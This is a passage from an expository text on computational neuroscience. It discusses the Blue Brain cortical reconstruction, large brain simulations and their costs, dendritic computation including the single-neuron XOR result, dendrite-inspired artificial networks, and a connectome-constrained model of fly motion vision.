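
The next step was to make each model cell fire like a real one. Markram and colleagues distinguished 11 electrical types from the responses of more than 3,900 neurons to injected current. Some cells fire steadily, while others stutter or begin with a burst. Combining shape and electrical behaviour gave 207 types. For each type, they spread up to 13 kinds of Hodgkin–Huxley-style channels over a traced cell, and a search algorithm adjusted the channel densities until the model matched features of the recordings, such as the height and frequency of spikes. They then tested the models on stimuli that the search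 had not used and kept about 40% of the models.

As in the crustacean circuit, other sets of conductances might fit equally well, so these densities can't be treated as measurements. This matters little if the cells only need to fire realistically, but it matters more when the model is used to predict what happens when a drug blocks one of the channels.

To place synapses, the program started with every site where an axon passed very close to a dendrite, since a synapse can form only there. The circuit had about 638 million such sites, far more than real axons use. The program removed some of them at random, then deleted connections with too few contacts, because connected cortical neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, it deleted more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the share of connected pairs matched measurements. This left about 37 million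 synapses, or 6% of the candidate sites, in 8 million connections.

The circuit's own neurons supply only a fifth of the synapses on its dendrites. Markram and colleagues estimated the rest from the space left on the dendrites, assuming typical spacing between synapses, which brought the total to 184 million. A separate estimate from electron microscopy gave 182 million. The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't test whether the model connects the right neurons.

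The last step was to set the strength of the synapses. With published conductances, the simulated synapses produced voltage changes that were too small. Markram and colleagues attributed this to the way conductance is measured. An electrode in the cell body cannot fully control the voltage at synapses out on the dendrites, so it registers too little current. They raised the conductances roughly threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones, so that the voltage changes matched recordings. In ten kinds of connection not used for this correction, the simulated and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6. The vast majority of the circuit's 1,941 kinds of connection had no conductance measurements, so they gave these the average of a broader class.

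### Behaviour that nobody fitted

Markram and colleagues first ran the circuit with a steady current into every cell and a calcium concentration of 2 millimolar (mM) in the surrounding fluid, the usual level in experiments on brain slices. The neurons fired in synchronised bursts about once a second. At 1 mM, which is closer to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly.

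This happens because calcium outside a neuron affects how readily its synapses release transmitter, and the excitatory synapses in the model are more sensitive to it than the inhibitory ones. Lowering the calcium from 2 to 1.3 mM shifted the balance between excitatory and inhibitory responses by a factor of about 3.5 in favour of inhibition. The team then recorded from real slices with a grid of 60 electrodes, and lowering the calcium abolished the bursts there too. This is probably the best evidence for the reconstruction, because the simulation predicted the switch in the whole network's activity before the experiment, using calcium sensitivities measured in individual connections.

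They also compared the circuit with recordings from living animals without changing its parameters, a policy they called "zero tweak". They imitated the flick of a whisker by sending one pulse through 60 fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. As in rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally responded first, but fewer cells reduced their firing than in the animals. Other researchers had found that some cortical neurons fire in step with the surrounding population ("choristers") while others fire independently ("soloists"). The simulated circuit contained both, with somewhat too many choristers.

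"Zero tweak" needs a qualification, because the calcium level worked as one adjustable setting. Markram and colleagues ran these comparisons close to the level at which the circuit switches between its two states, and they report that it reproduces the findings from living animals only there. Most of these runs used about 1.25 mM, whereas the measurements they cite for living brains are mostly between 0.9 and 1.1 mM. The circuit also failed to reproduce the alternation between active and silent periods that occurs in living cortex. It has no glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), and its synapses do not undergo the lasting changes involved in learning.

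The project was more explicit about which parameters could be adjusted in its later model. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) simulated 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses across eight subregions of the rat's touch cortex. Once they had set a parameter using data from single cells or synapses, they did not change it to improve the network's behaviour. That left ten free parameters, which describe the input from brain regions outside the model. With one setting of these parameters, the model reproduced five published experiments, although two of these had helped to calibrate it.

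*Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* explains that the modelled neurons still lack most of their synapses, so the simulation injects random conductances into their cell bodies to replace the missing input. Isbister and colleagues also built a second version with a different wiring rule, in which inhibitory neurons connect to their targets as they do in electron microscope data from mice. Responses to a stimulus became stronger in the excitatory cells of the upper layers and weaker in those of the deeper layers.

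### Larger simulations and their cost

In 2020 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. It had about 52,000 biophysically detailed neurons, surrounded by about 179,000 simpler "point" neurons with no dendrites. The researchers adjusted the model's connection strengths to match recordings. They also built a version that had the same wiring but used only point neurons. The two versions had similar distributions of firing rates, so including dendrites in this model made little difference to that measure.

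The institute and several Japanese partners then simulated the entire mouse cortex, including dendrites and ion channels, on the supercomputer Fugaku. In *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), a news release from Japan's University of Electro-Communications, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute calls the result "a technical milestone". That description is fair, because the simulation showed that a machine could run a model of this size but has not yet produced biological findings.

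Other simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons are much simpler. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of rat touch cortex, Markram and colleagues | 31,000 | 37 million | Ion channels and dendrites |
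| Rat touch cortex, Isbister and colleagues | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | Ion channels and dendrites |
| Whole mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Ion channels and dendrites |
| Human-scale brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire |

The Fugaku run used 145,728 of the machine's nodes, each a small computer. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 nodes with 11.2 million processor cores, which together performed 24 quadrillion calculations a second. Even much smaller detailed models are slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reports that simulating ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of rat touch cortex takes about six days on 120 processors. That is more than 800 times slower than the brain, so researchers cannot easily rerun such a model with thousands of different settings.

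To save memory in its human-scale model, CerebroSim can regenerate a synapse from a random-number formula each time the sending neuron fires, instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regenerating synapses works only because they are random draws that never change. The model therefore cannot learn, and no synapse in it corresponds to a particular synapse in a person. Brain scans determine only how many neurons each small block of tissue contains and how strongly the blocks connect to one another. As evidence that the activity is realistic, Feng and colleagues plot the firing of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions and describe how the plots differ.

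In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) offer a better standard for judging models than size. They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

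The main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are reportedly now memory and the speed of the links between processors, not computing power. The shortage of data is more serious, because researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. No one knows which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

### Questions the detail can answer

Detailed models are most useful when the question is about a physical signal. An electrode between neurons picks up the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the activity of many cells. In 2013 members of the Blue Brain team calculated this signal from thousands of simulated neurons and found that currents through voltage-dependent channels contributed more to it than synaptic currents and the passive currents that flow back out through the membrane. Researchers had long assumed that the signal came mainly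 from the synaptic and passive currents. A network of rate units could not have addressed this question, since it has no currents and its units have no position in space.

Later studies reused the project's circuits. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* describes a simulation of the light signal a camera would record from dyed cortex. *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit reveals the impact* describes a circuit of 27,962 neurons coupled to a model of the cells' energy supply, built to study ageing.

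Drugs are a harder case because a drug may act on one kind of receptor while doctors see its effect in an EEG, a scalp recording that combines the activity of huge numbers of cells. Bossard and colleagues argue that simplified models, which describe whole populations of neurons but keep the relevant receptor properties, are often more practical for linking the drug's action on receptors to the EEG. They also warn that reproducing the large-scale signal does not identify a unique molecular cause, which is another example of degeneracy.

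These simulations have not explained how an animal recognises an object or makes a decision. Markram and colleagues tested whether single neurons respond differently to inputs at two nearby places. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. The researchers told the inputs apart by applying a statistical test to the spikes, but nothing in the circuit used the difference to choose an action. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination*, a study of electrical stimulation, comes closer to perception by simulating the stimulation patterns used in behavioural experiments. The model provides the neural activity, but the choices still come from animals.

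### Miłkowski's objection

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski thinks this gap reveals a problem with how Blue Brain was conceived. As a mechanist, he stresses that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. A hat left in a car, for example, is not part of what makes the car move. Until modellers name the phenomenon they want to explain, they can't decide which details belong in the model or test whether it succeeds. Including every detail doesn't solve this, because a model as complicated as the brain would be just as hard to understand.

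Miłkowski concludes that Blue Brain describes a piece of cortex without explaining anything in particular, especially because biologists have not agreed on what such a piece does. He regards it as an environment for building explanatory models. The work on the local field potential was one of these, because its aim was to find the source of a specific signal.

He contrasts it with Spaun, a model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012. Spaun has 2.5 million simplified spiking neurons, arranged in groups that correspond to brain areas. It receives images and responds by writing with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks without any change to the model, including copying a handwritten digit, recalling a list, counting, learning which of three choices gives the most reward, and completing patterns like those in an intelligence test. Spaun is meant to explain how one brain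 switches flexibly between tasks, and each of its parts has a proposed role in that.

Miłkowski does not think Spaun fully succeeds either. Its builders did not define task-switching precisely, so it is hard to say what would count as a failure. For instance, people have trouble switching away from a task they have just been strongly engaged in, and Spaun does not reproduce this. He considers Spaun at most a plausible account of how the brain might switch tasks.

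The dispute affected the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that began in 2013 with planned funding of more than €1 billion and extended Blue Brain's approach towards the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction, after its leaders moved research on cognition out of the core programme. Markram, for his part, had said that Spaun was not a model of the brain.

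Miłkowski also complained that nobody had published a test of the Blue Brain circuit as a whole. The 2015 reconstruction included such a test, but Markram and colleagues still did not name one phenomenon for the circuit to explain. They instead describe the reconstruction as a reference point for other work. For example, if their wiring rule fails in another species or brain region, that would show that the wiring there follows a different rule.

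They also used the circuit to check a simpler theory. Neurons in living cortex often fire almost independently of one another, which is puzzling because they share so much input. In 2010 Alfonso Renart and colleagues had shown in a model that inhibition could track the shared excitation and cancel it. Markram and colleagues found the same cancellation in their circuit, though they had not designed it to do this.

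A detailed model is useful here because a theorist who leaves out dendrites and cell types needs to know whether the result still holds when they are included. The Allen Institute made the same kind of check for firing rates when it compared detailed and point neurons. But such a check only compares two models, and if they disagree, the error could be in either one. Defending the reconstruction this way also means accepting much of Miłkowski's point, because each check began with a particular phenomenon, such as independent firing.

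### A test case with known wiring

Little of this carries over to artificial neural networks. The calcium switch relies on transmitter release, and the explanation of the local field potential relies on currents spread out in space, neither of which artificial networks have. But researchers can still check methods of analysis in the same way, by applying them to a system where the answer is already known.

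Markram and colleagues used their simulated circuit to test a method for interpreting wiring diagrams. In 2015 Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues reconstructed a tiny block of mouse cortex from electron microscope images. They found that connected neurons shared more synapses than they would if synapses formed at random wherever an axon touched a dendrite. Markram and colleagues applied the same analysis to their own circuit and found a comparable excess. Their program had produced it by deleting the connections with few contacts, without any information about what each neuron responds to. Such an excess therefore shows that chance contact alone does not explain the wiring, but it does not show that neurons select each other for their function.

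Researchers who study language models can run the same kind of check on networks trained to contain a known mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule task. A simulated cortex is less useful for this purpose because its builders know every cell and synapse but not what the circuit computes. Researchers can use it to test methods that try to recover wiring or electrical signals, but not to check whether a method for finding computations has found the right one.

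## Dendrites and how much one neuron computes

In the Blue Brain reconstruction, the effect of an input to a neuron depends on where it arrives on the dendrites and on what is happening nearby, which is not true of the units in an artificial network. If dendrites do much of the computing before a signal reaches the cell body, one neuron may correspond to a small network of artificial units rather than a single unit.

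### Branches with their own voltage

Dendrites are thin, and charge that enters at one point leaks out as it spreads. The voltage at the tip of a branch can therefore be very different from the voltage at the cell body. Modellers deal with this by a method that Wilfrid Rall introduced around 1960. They divide the tree into short compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage, and write one equation for each:

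$$C_j\frac{dV_j}{dt} = -I_{channels} + I_{synapses} + \sum_k g_{jk}(V_k - V_j)$$

The left side and the channel currents are the same as in the Hodgkin–Huxley equation. The last term is new and gives the current that flows into compartment $j$ from each neighbour $k$, which depends on the voltage difference between the two compartments and on how easily current passes between them ($g_{jk}$).

What makes a dendrite more than a leaky cable is that some of its channels respond to voltage. The most important for this section is the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many excitatory synapses. The transmitter glutamate opens it, but at rest a magnesium ion plugs the pore, and the plug comes out only when the voltage rises. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the fraction of the conductance that is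 free of the plug. At their magnesium concentration it is

$$G = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.077V}/3.57}$$

with $V$ in millivolts. At −75 mV, $G$ is 0.01, so the synapse passes almost no current through these receptors. At −40 mV it is 0.14, and at −20 mV it is 0.43. Synapses that are active together on one branch thus strengthen each other, since each raises the voltage and unplugs the others' receptors. This can run away into a local spike, much as sodium current does in the squid axon. Dendrites can also produce calcium and sodium spikes.

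*Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that in 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. The first layer corresponds to the dendritic branches and the second to the threshold at the cell body.

### Why one threshold unit cannot compute XOR

The standard example of a function that needs two layers is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A hallway light with a switch at each end often works this way. If the light is off, flipping one switch turns it on, and flipping both leaves it off.

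Suppose a unit multiplies inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, the unit would have to meet four conditions.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 \le \theta$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 > \theta$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 > \theta$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ |

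Both weights must exceed the threshold, so their sum exceeds $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, the sum also exceeds $\theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold works. Replacing the threshold with a smoother function doesn't help if that function never falls as the total rises. Each input has to raise the output by itself, so both weights must be positive, and the total is therefore largest when both inputs are on.

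*A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite*, a review of dendritic signalling, notes that the first artificial networks could compute AND, OR and NOT but not XOR, and that adding a layer solved this. Three threshold units can compute XOR if all the input weights are 1. The first has a threshold of 0.5 and fires if at least one input is on. The second has a threshold of 1.5 and fires only if both are on. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and fires if the result is above 0.5.

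### A dendrite that responds to one input but not to two

A single unit could also compute XOR if its output rose and then fell as its total input increased. With both weights at 1, it would need to respond to a total of 1 but not to 0 or 2. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) found a response with this shape in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. They recorded from the dendrites of pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of human cortex, using tissue surgically removed from epilepsy patients. Unlike ordinary all-or-nothing spikes, the calcium spikes in these dendrites were largest when the stimulus just reached threshold and smaller when it was stronger.

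The team built this behaviour into a compartmental model by adding a current whose size depends on the dendrite's voltage when the spike begins. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the scaling factor is

$$K = e^{-(V + 36)/11.7}$$

The threshold is −36 mV, where $K$ is 1. The current is at 92% of its threshold strength if one input brings the dendrite to −35 mV, but at only 11% if two inputs together bring it to −10 mV. The dendrite therefore spikes for either input alone but does not produce a full spike when both arrive together.

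The recordings established the shape of the response, but the XOR result came from the model. Nobody delivered two separate input streams to a living human dendrite and observed it computing XOR. It is also unclear whether other species share the response. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, states that the corresponding rat cells lack this current. Matthew Larkum, who led the recordings, was more cautious when the work appeared. He told journalists, in remarks republished by ECN Berlin, that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, or about how they operate when the whole brain is active.

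Li and colleagues tested the model under more realistic input. They simulated three human neurons of different shapes and stimulated each through two groups of synapses. When the synapses fired at random times, either group alone made the cell body spike. Both together held the dendrite at a high voltage, which spread to the cell body and stopped it from spiking. This pattern appeared in at least 18 out of 20 runs with new random inputs. When all the synapses fired at the same instant, the pattern did not appear in any arrangement they tried, because the voltage dropped back before it could stop the cell body from spiking.

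The result also depended on how often the synapses fired. In one case, the cell kept spiking when 140 synapses fired 10 times a second, but fell silent when the same 140 fired 40 times a second. The neuron's response rises and then falls as its input gets stronger, so it computes XOR only when the inputs have suitable strengths and timing. A unit whose activation function only rises cannot compute XOR under any conditions.

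### A deep network trained to imitate one neuron

The XOR result shows that a neuron can do something one simple unit can't, but not how many units it would take to match the neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure this by training artificial networks to copy a neuron's behaviour.

Beniaguev and colleagues used a simulated neuron, a compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's touch cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They sent random spikes to its synapses and recorded its response. They then gave the same spikes to an artificial network, which had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

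In a first test of the method, a network with a single hidden unit copied a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron almost perfectly. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to copy the layer 5 cell, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to successive stretches of time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Its score for predicting spikes was 0.991, which means that, given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigns a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

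That score is less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for every spike. A network that wrongly predicted a spike in only 1% of those milliseconds would predict about ten false spikes for every real one.

The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, leaving only the simpler excitatory receptors. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now copied the cell just as well, although the cell still had its full tree and its other voltage-dependent channels. Synapses on the most distant branches hardly helped to predict the output any more. So most of the depth the network had needed came from the NMDA receptors. The version published in 2021 reports that copying the full cell takes five to eight layers, and copying the cell without NMDA receptors again takes one hidden layer.

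The network's weights were easy to interpret when it copied a single branch of a mouse neuron. For a branch with nine synapses, it needed only four hidden units. One of them responded most strongly when the synapses fired in order from the tip towards the cell body, as the branch itself does.

### Why depth does not measure useful computation

*In the Spotlight*, a page from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, converts the result into 600 to 900 "point neurons" per cortical neuron. Seven layers of 128 units make 896. This number depends on the network used to imitate the neuron as well as on the neuron itself. Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network might do as well.

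In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a model with some of a neuron's general features. It keeps a set of internal variables that fade at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell, and updates them at every time step through a network with one hidden layer. A second version first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses in groups, like inputs on one branch. Both versions copied the same simulated neuron to the same standard as the original network, with far fewer parameters.

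| Imitating network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory network | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory network with branches | 8,000 |

The convolutional network has no memory, so it has to recompute the cell's state from a long record of past spikes, which accounts for much of its size. The branched version does well partly because its builders specified which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy falls when they scramble this information.

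A neuron's measured complexity varies a thousandfold with the model used to imitate it, so it can't be a property of the neuron alone. Comparing several cells using the same kind of model is more reasonable. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a 2024 preprint, does this and ranks human pyramidal neurons as more complex than those of rats, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors.

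Even a perfect measure of how hard a neuron is to imitate would not show how much useful computation the neuron does. Predicting how a crumpled sheet of paper will fall might also take a large network, though the paper isn't solving a problem. The simulated cell received random input and had no task, and Spieler and colleagues point out that imitating another neuron is not a biologically relevant task for a neuron. To show that the complexity is useful, someone would have to find an animal's neuron using it for something.

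Training can also change every weight in a seven-layer network, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning in a neuron changes only the first layer, the synapses, and that the cell's biophysics fixes the rest. On this account, a neuron that takes seven layers to imitate can't learn everything that a seven-layer network can.

The weaker claim that one simple unit is not enough to imitate a neuron still holds. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate imitation took between 10 and 20 variables that fade over time, which a rate unit lacks, and a strongly nonlinear way of combining inputs.

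### Artificial networks with dendrites

If dendrites are useful for computing, adding something like them to an artificial network might improve it. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) built networks with a layer of "dendrites" followed by a layer of "cell bodies". Each dendrite receives 16 pixels of an image and sends its output to a single cell body. In the ordinary networks used for comparison, every unit receives all the pixels and connects to every unit in the next layer.

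The dendritic and ordinary networks were trained to classify images, ranging from handwritten digits to small colour photographs. The best dendritic networks were only slightly more accurate than the best ordinary ones, but dendritic networks could match the ordinary networks' best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its training images and does worse on new ones.

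Much of the saving comes from the wiring. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a unit that receives all of them has 49 times as many input weights as a dendrite that receives 16. To test whether any sparse wiring would work as well, Chavlis and Poirazi also trained networks with randomly placed connections and the same restricted input from the image. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the tree-like arrangement also seems to help.

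But the "dendrites" here are ordinary units. They have no NMDA receptors, and none responds less when its input gets stronger. Chavlis and Poirazi acknowledge that a machine-learning researcher could regard the model as a sparse network. Their most efficient version gives each dendrite a small patch of the image, similar to how convolutional networks work, so a fully connected network is a weak baseline. Having fewer parameters did not reduce computation during training, because the software calculated the missing connections and then set them to zero.

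Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, put more of the biology in. Each compartment of their model neurons, which they call DendriNet, combines excitation $E$, inhibition $I$ and input from its outer branches in one of two ways. In the additive version it subtracts the inhibition. In the "shunting" version inhibition divides the response, as it does when it lets excitatory current drain out of a real cell. For an outermost branch the shunting rule is

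$$u = \frac{E}{1 + E + I}$$

With $E = 4$, raising the inhibition from 0 to 5 lowers the shunting response from 0.8 to 0.4 and the additive response from 4 to −1.

On small colour photographs, small groups of neurons with dendrites outperformed groups without dendrites that had the same number of connections. The advantage shrank as the groups grew. With 64 neurons and 1,200 connections per neuron, it was small under the additive rule and not clearly present under the shunting rule. The team also compared trees of different depths with the same number of neurons, compartments, connections and parameters. Deeper trees were no better on clean images. Deeper trees with shunting were more robust to noise, while the additive rule was more robust to large changes in overall brightness.

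These results suggest that dendrites let a network do more with few neurons, and that adding neurons can serve the same purpose. The comparison also depends on what the experimenter holds equal. Matching the number of neurons favours dendrites, since a neuron in this study can have 120 compartments. Matching the number of connections in the finished network can also understate the resources needed for training, because choosing the best connections may require a much larger set of candidate weights.

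Other recent comparisons are similarly mixed:

- *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) used a task in which the categories differ mainly in how the inputs vary together. DendriNet beat ordinary networks of the same depth and number of parameters when its trees were deep, and only equalled them when the trees were shallow. It is unclear which of its features made the difference.
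- *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026) gave shunting and additive networks the same starting weights, connections and training. Shunting had no reliable advantage, and in one comparison it was half a percentage point worse.
- *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) used an alternative to the usual training method. Dendrites made no significant difference on handwritten digits but helped on Japanese characters, which are harder to classify.

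The evidence supports a modest benefit, mainly in small networks and on some harder tasks. It doesn't show that artificial networks in general lack something they need.

### Does leaving out biology have a cost?

In *The cost of unmodeled biological complexity in artificial neural networks*, Bikić, Kaspar and Pernice (2025) argue that tests like these may measure the wrong thing. Engineers build networks to approximate a function, and they keep a piece of biology only if it helps with that. This rules out ion channels, because a single channel opens and closes partly at random and, in the usual description, has no memory of what it did before, so training cannot improve it. Yet every spike depends on such channels. Bikić and colleagues suspect that parts nobody optimises help make animal behaviour robust, meaning able to cope with noise, surprises and mistakes. If so, a design method that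 discards these parts will produce systems that do well on their benchmarks but are fragile elsewhere.

Artificial networks do use randomness, for example when training temporarily switches off units at random. Bikić and colleagues reply that engineers add this randomness from outside and tune it to improve performance, whereas a neuron's randomness is part of its structure.

Bikić and colleagues have little positive evidence that ion channels contribute to intelligence, and they concede that no causal link can yet be inferred. They point out that the squid's giant axon has two basic groups of voltage-gated channels while human neurons have a great many, and suggest that the variety may reflect the harder tasks that humans solve. But the model neurons of the crustacean stomach circuit needed eight currents each, even though that circuit only moves the stomach.

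The main reply to the argument is that a larger network of simple units can compute the same function. Three threshold units compute XOR without a calcium current, and the seven-layer network, which has no channels, reproduced the output of a cell with 12 types of them. On this view, a model without dendrites needs some extra units but loses no abilities. This view fits the claim by some navigation researchers that few biological details shape the algorithm.

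The reply is right about what a network can represent, but it may be wrong about what a network will learn, because training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, networks had to learn several tasks at once by trial and error, and in ordinary networks the weight changes that helped with one task interfered with the others. A network with dendrites did far better than an ordinary one with 500,000 more parameters, and even ordinary networks with 1.7 million more did not match it. The dendritic network also kept most of its units inactive at any time, so dendrites may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result counts against the idea that size alone always makes up for missing structure.

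Neurons have dendrites partly for reasons unrelated to computing a function. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* notes that dendrites provide a large surface for synapses within the limited space of a skull. A network on an ordinary chip doesn't have to fit its connections onto a membrane, so an optimisation explanation that relies on this constraint doesn't apply to it, even if the explanation accounts well for the shape of real neurons.

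### Populations instead of single neurons

The implementation-level explanation of the dendritic XOR response relies on a calcium current that weakens as the voltage rises, so it doesn't carry over to a network of simple units. The algorithmic description, that the neuron combines inputs nonlinearly in small groups and then combines the results, carries over more easily. An artificial network can follow the same steps with several units where the cortex might use one cell. Someone looking for these steps in the network would have to examine groups of units, and might find nothing by examining each unit separately.

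Many explanations in neuroscience concern the pattern of activity across a population, such as which sounds it distinguishes, and do not depend on matching units to cells. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025) compared squirrel monkeys with networks trained to recognise speech. The researchers predicted the spikes at each recording site from a weighted combination of the activity of a whole network layer. For most sites, the best layers predicted the spikes better than a standard model based on the loudness of each frequency. At some sites, they captured nearly all of the variation that any model could predict, in time windows as short as 20 milliseconds. The networks had no dendrites and were not trained on monkey recordings.

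A population of artificial units can evidently match a population of neurons closely even if its units differ from individual neurons, though the monkeys and the networks may still process sound by different steps. The Allen Institute's comparison of detailed and point neurons in mouse visual cortex supports the same conclusion, at least for the spread of firing rates.

A population account can still fail if it leaves out information that the cells store. The fading variables in the work of Spieler and colleagues are internal to the neuron, and its current firing rate doesn't reveal them. Two populations could fire identically now but respond differently to the next input because their dendrites are in different states. An account that uses only firing rates would not distinguish them. Such an account is safe to use where these hidden states make little difference to what the population does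 next, which researchers have to check for each circuit.

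## The fly's motion vision, modelled from its wiring diagram

Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's brain with electron microscopes, so a modeller can fix the connections as measured and train only the properties that the map leaves out. The Blue Brain team, by contrast, inferred most of its model's wiring from a sample of cells, and builders of artificial networks usually use training to determine which connections matter.

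This map, the connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. A model also needs values for the strength of each synapse and for each cell's response speed and resting voltage, which the connectome does not show. The fly's motion-detecting circuit is a good test of whether training can supply these values, because physiologists have already recorded from many of its cells.

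### How a fly detects motion

A fruit fly's eye has 700 to 900 facets, and behind each is a nearly identical column of neurons. Some cell types respond when the light gets brighter (ON cells) and others when it gets darker (OFF cells). The first cells that respond to the direction of movement are T4, which responds to bright edges, and T5, which responds to dark ones. Each has four subtypes, which respond most strongly to different directions.

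A single facet can't detect direction, since an edge crossing it causes the same change in light whichever way the edge is going, so a cell has to compare neighbouring facets at slightly different times. T4 does this with fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from one side. If a bright edge reaches the centre first, the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. If the edge comes from the inhibitory side, the inhibition starts earlier and cancels much of the excitation.

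### Measured wiring, trained parameters

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of this circuit called flyvis. It has 64 cell types in 721 columns, which makes 45,669 neurons with about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage follows

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{rest} + \sum_j s_{ij}\,n_{ij}\,\max(V_j, 0) + x_i$$

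The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the voltage $V_i$ changes, $V_i^{rest}$ is its resting value, and $x_i$ is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive. The connectome supplies $n_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ onto neuron $i$. Each of these synapses has strength $s_{ij}$, which is negative if the synapse is inhibitory. Many of these cells release more transmitter as their voltage rises, without spiking, so the output of neuron $j$ is zero below a threshold voltage and rises linearly above it. Flyvis is therefore close to a network of rate units with memory, except that every unit stands for an identified neuron.

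Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all synapses from one type to another share a strength. Because the modellers split one very large cell type into two parts, the model has 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 free parameters in total. Without the connectome, it would have had well over a million free parameters.

Training adjusted these parameters so that the model could estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of an image moves, in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small decoder network produced the estimate from only the cells' current activity, so it relied on the fly circuit to detect motion. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models this way, all with the same wiring but different final parameters.

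The training used no recordings from flies. When Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models with 26 experimental studies, the median across models gave the right ON or OFF preference for all 32 cell types in which it was known. The model that did best on the task got 30 of them right. As in the fly, T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, while their main input cells had no preferred direction. However, in the models that estimated optic flow most accurately, Tm4 cells responded to brief flashes with the wrong sign.

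With the measured wiring but random parameters, the models still predicted ON and OFF preferences well but did poorly on direction. Trained models also did poorly when given only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells. Knowing which neurons connect was enough to predict which cells would be selective for direction, but predicting their preferred direction also required synapse counts.

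### A whole fly brain without training

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 127,400 neurons in the fly's brain, built without training. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire cell, and the weight of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses. A separate prediction of each neuron's transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse on voltage, set at 0.275 mV.

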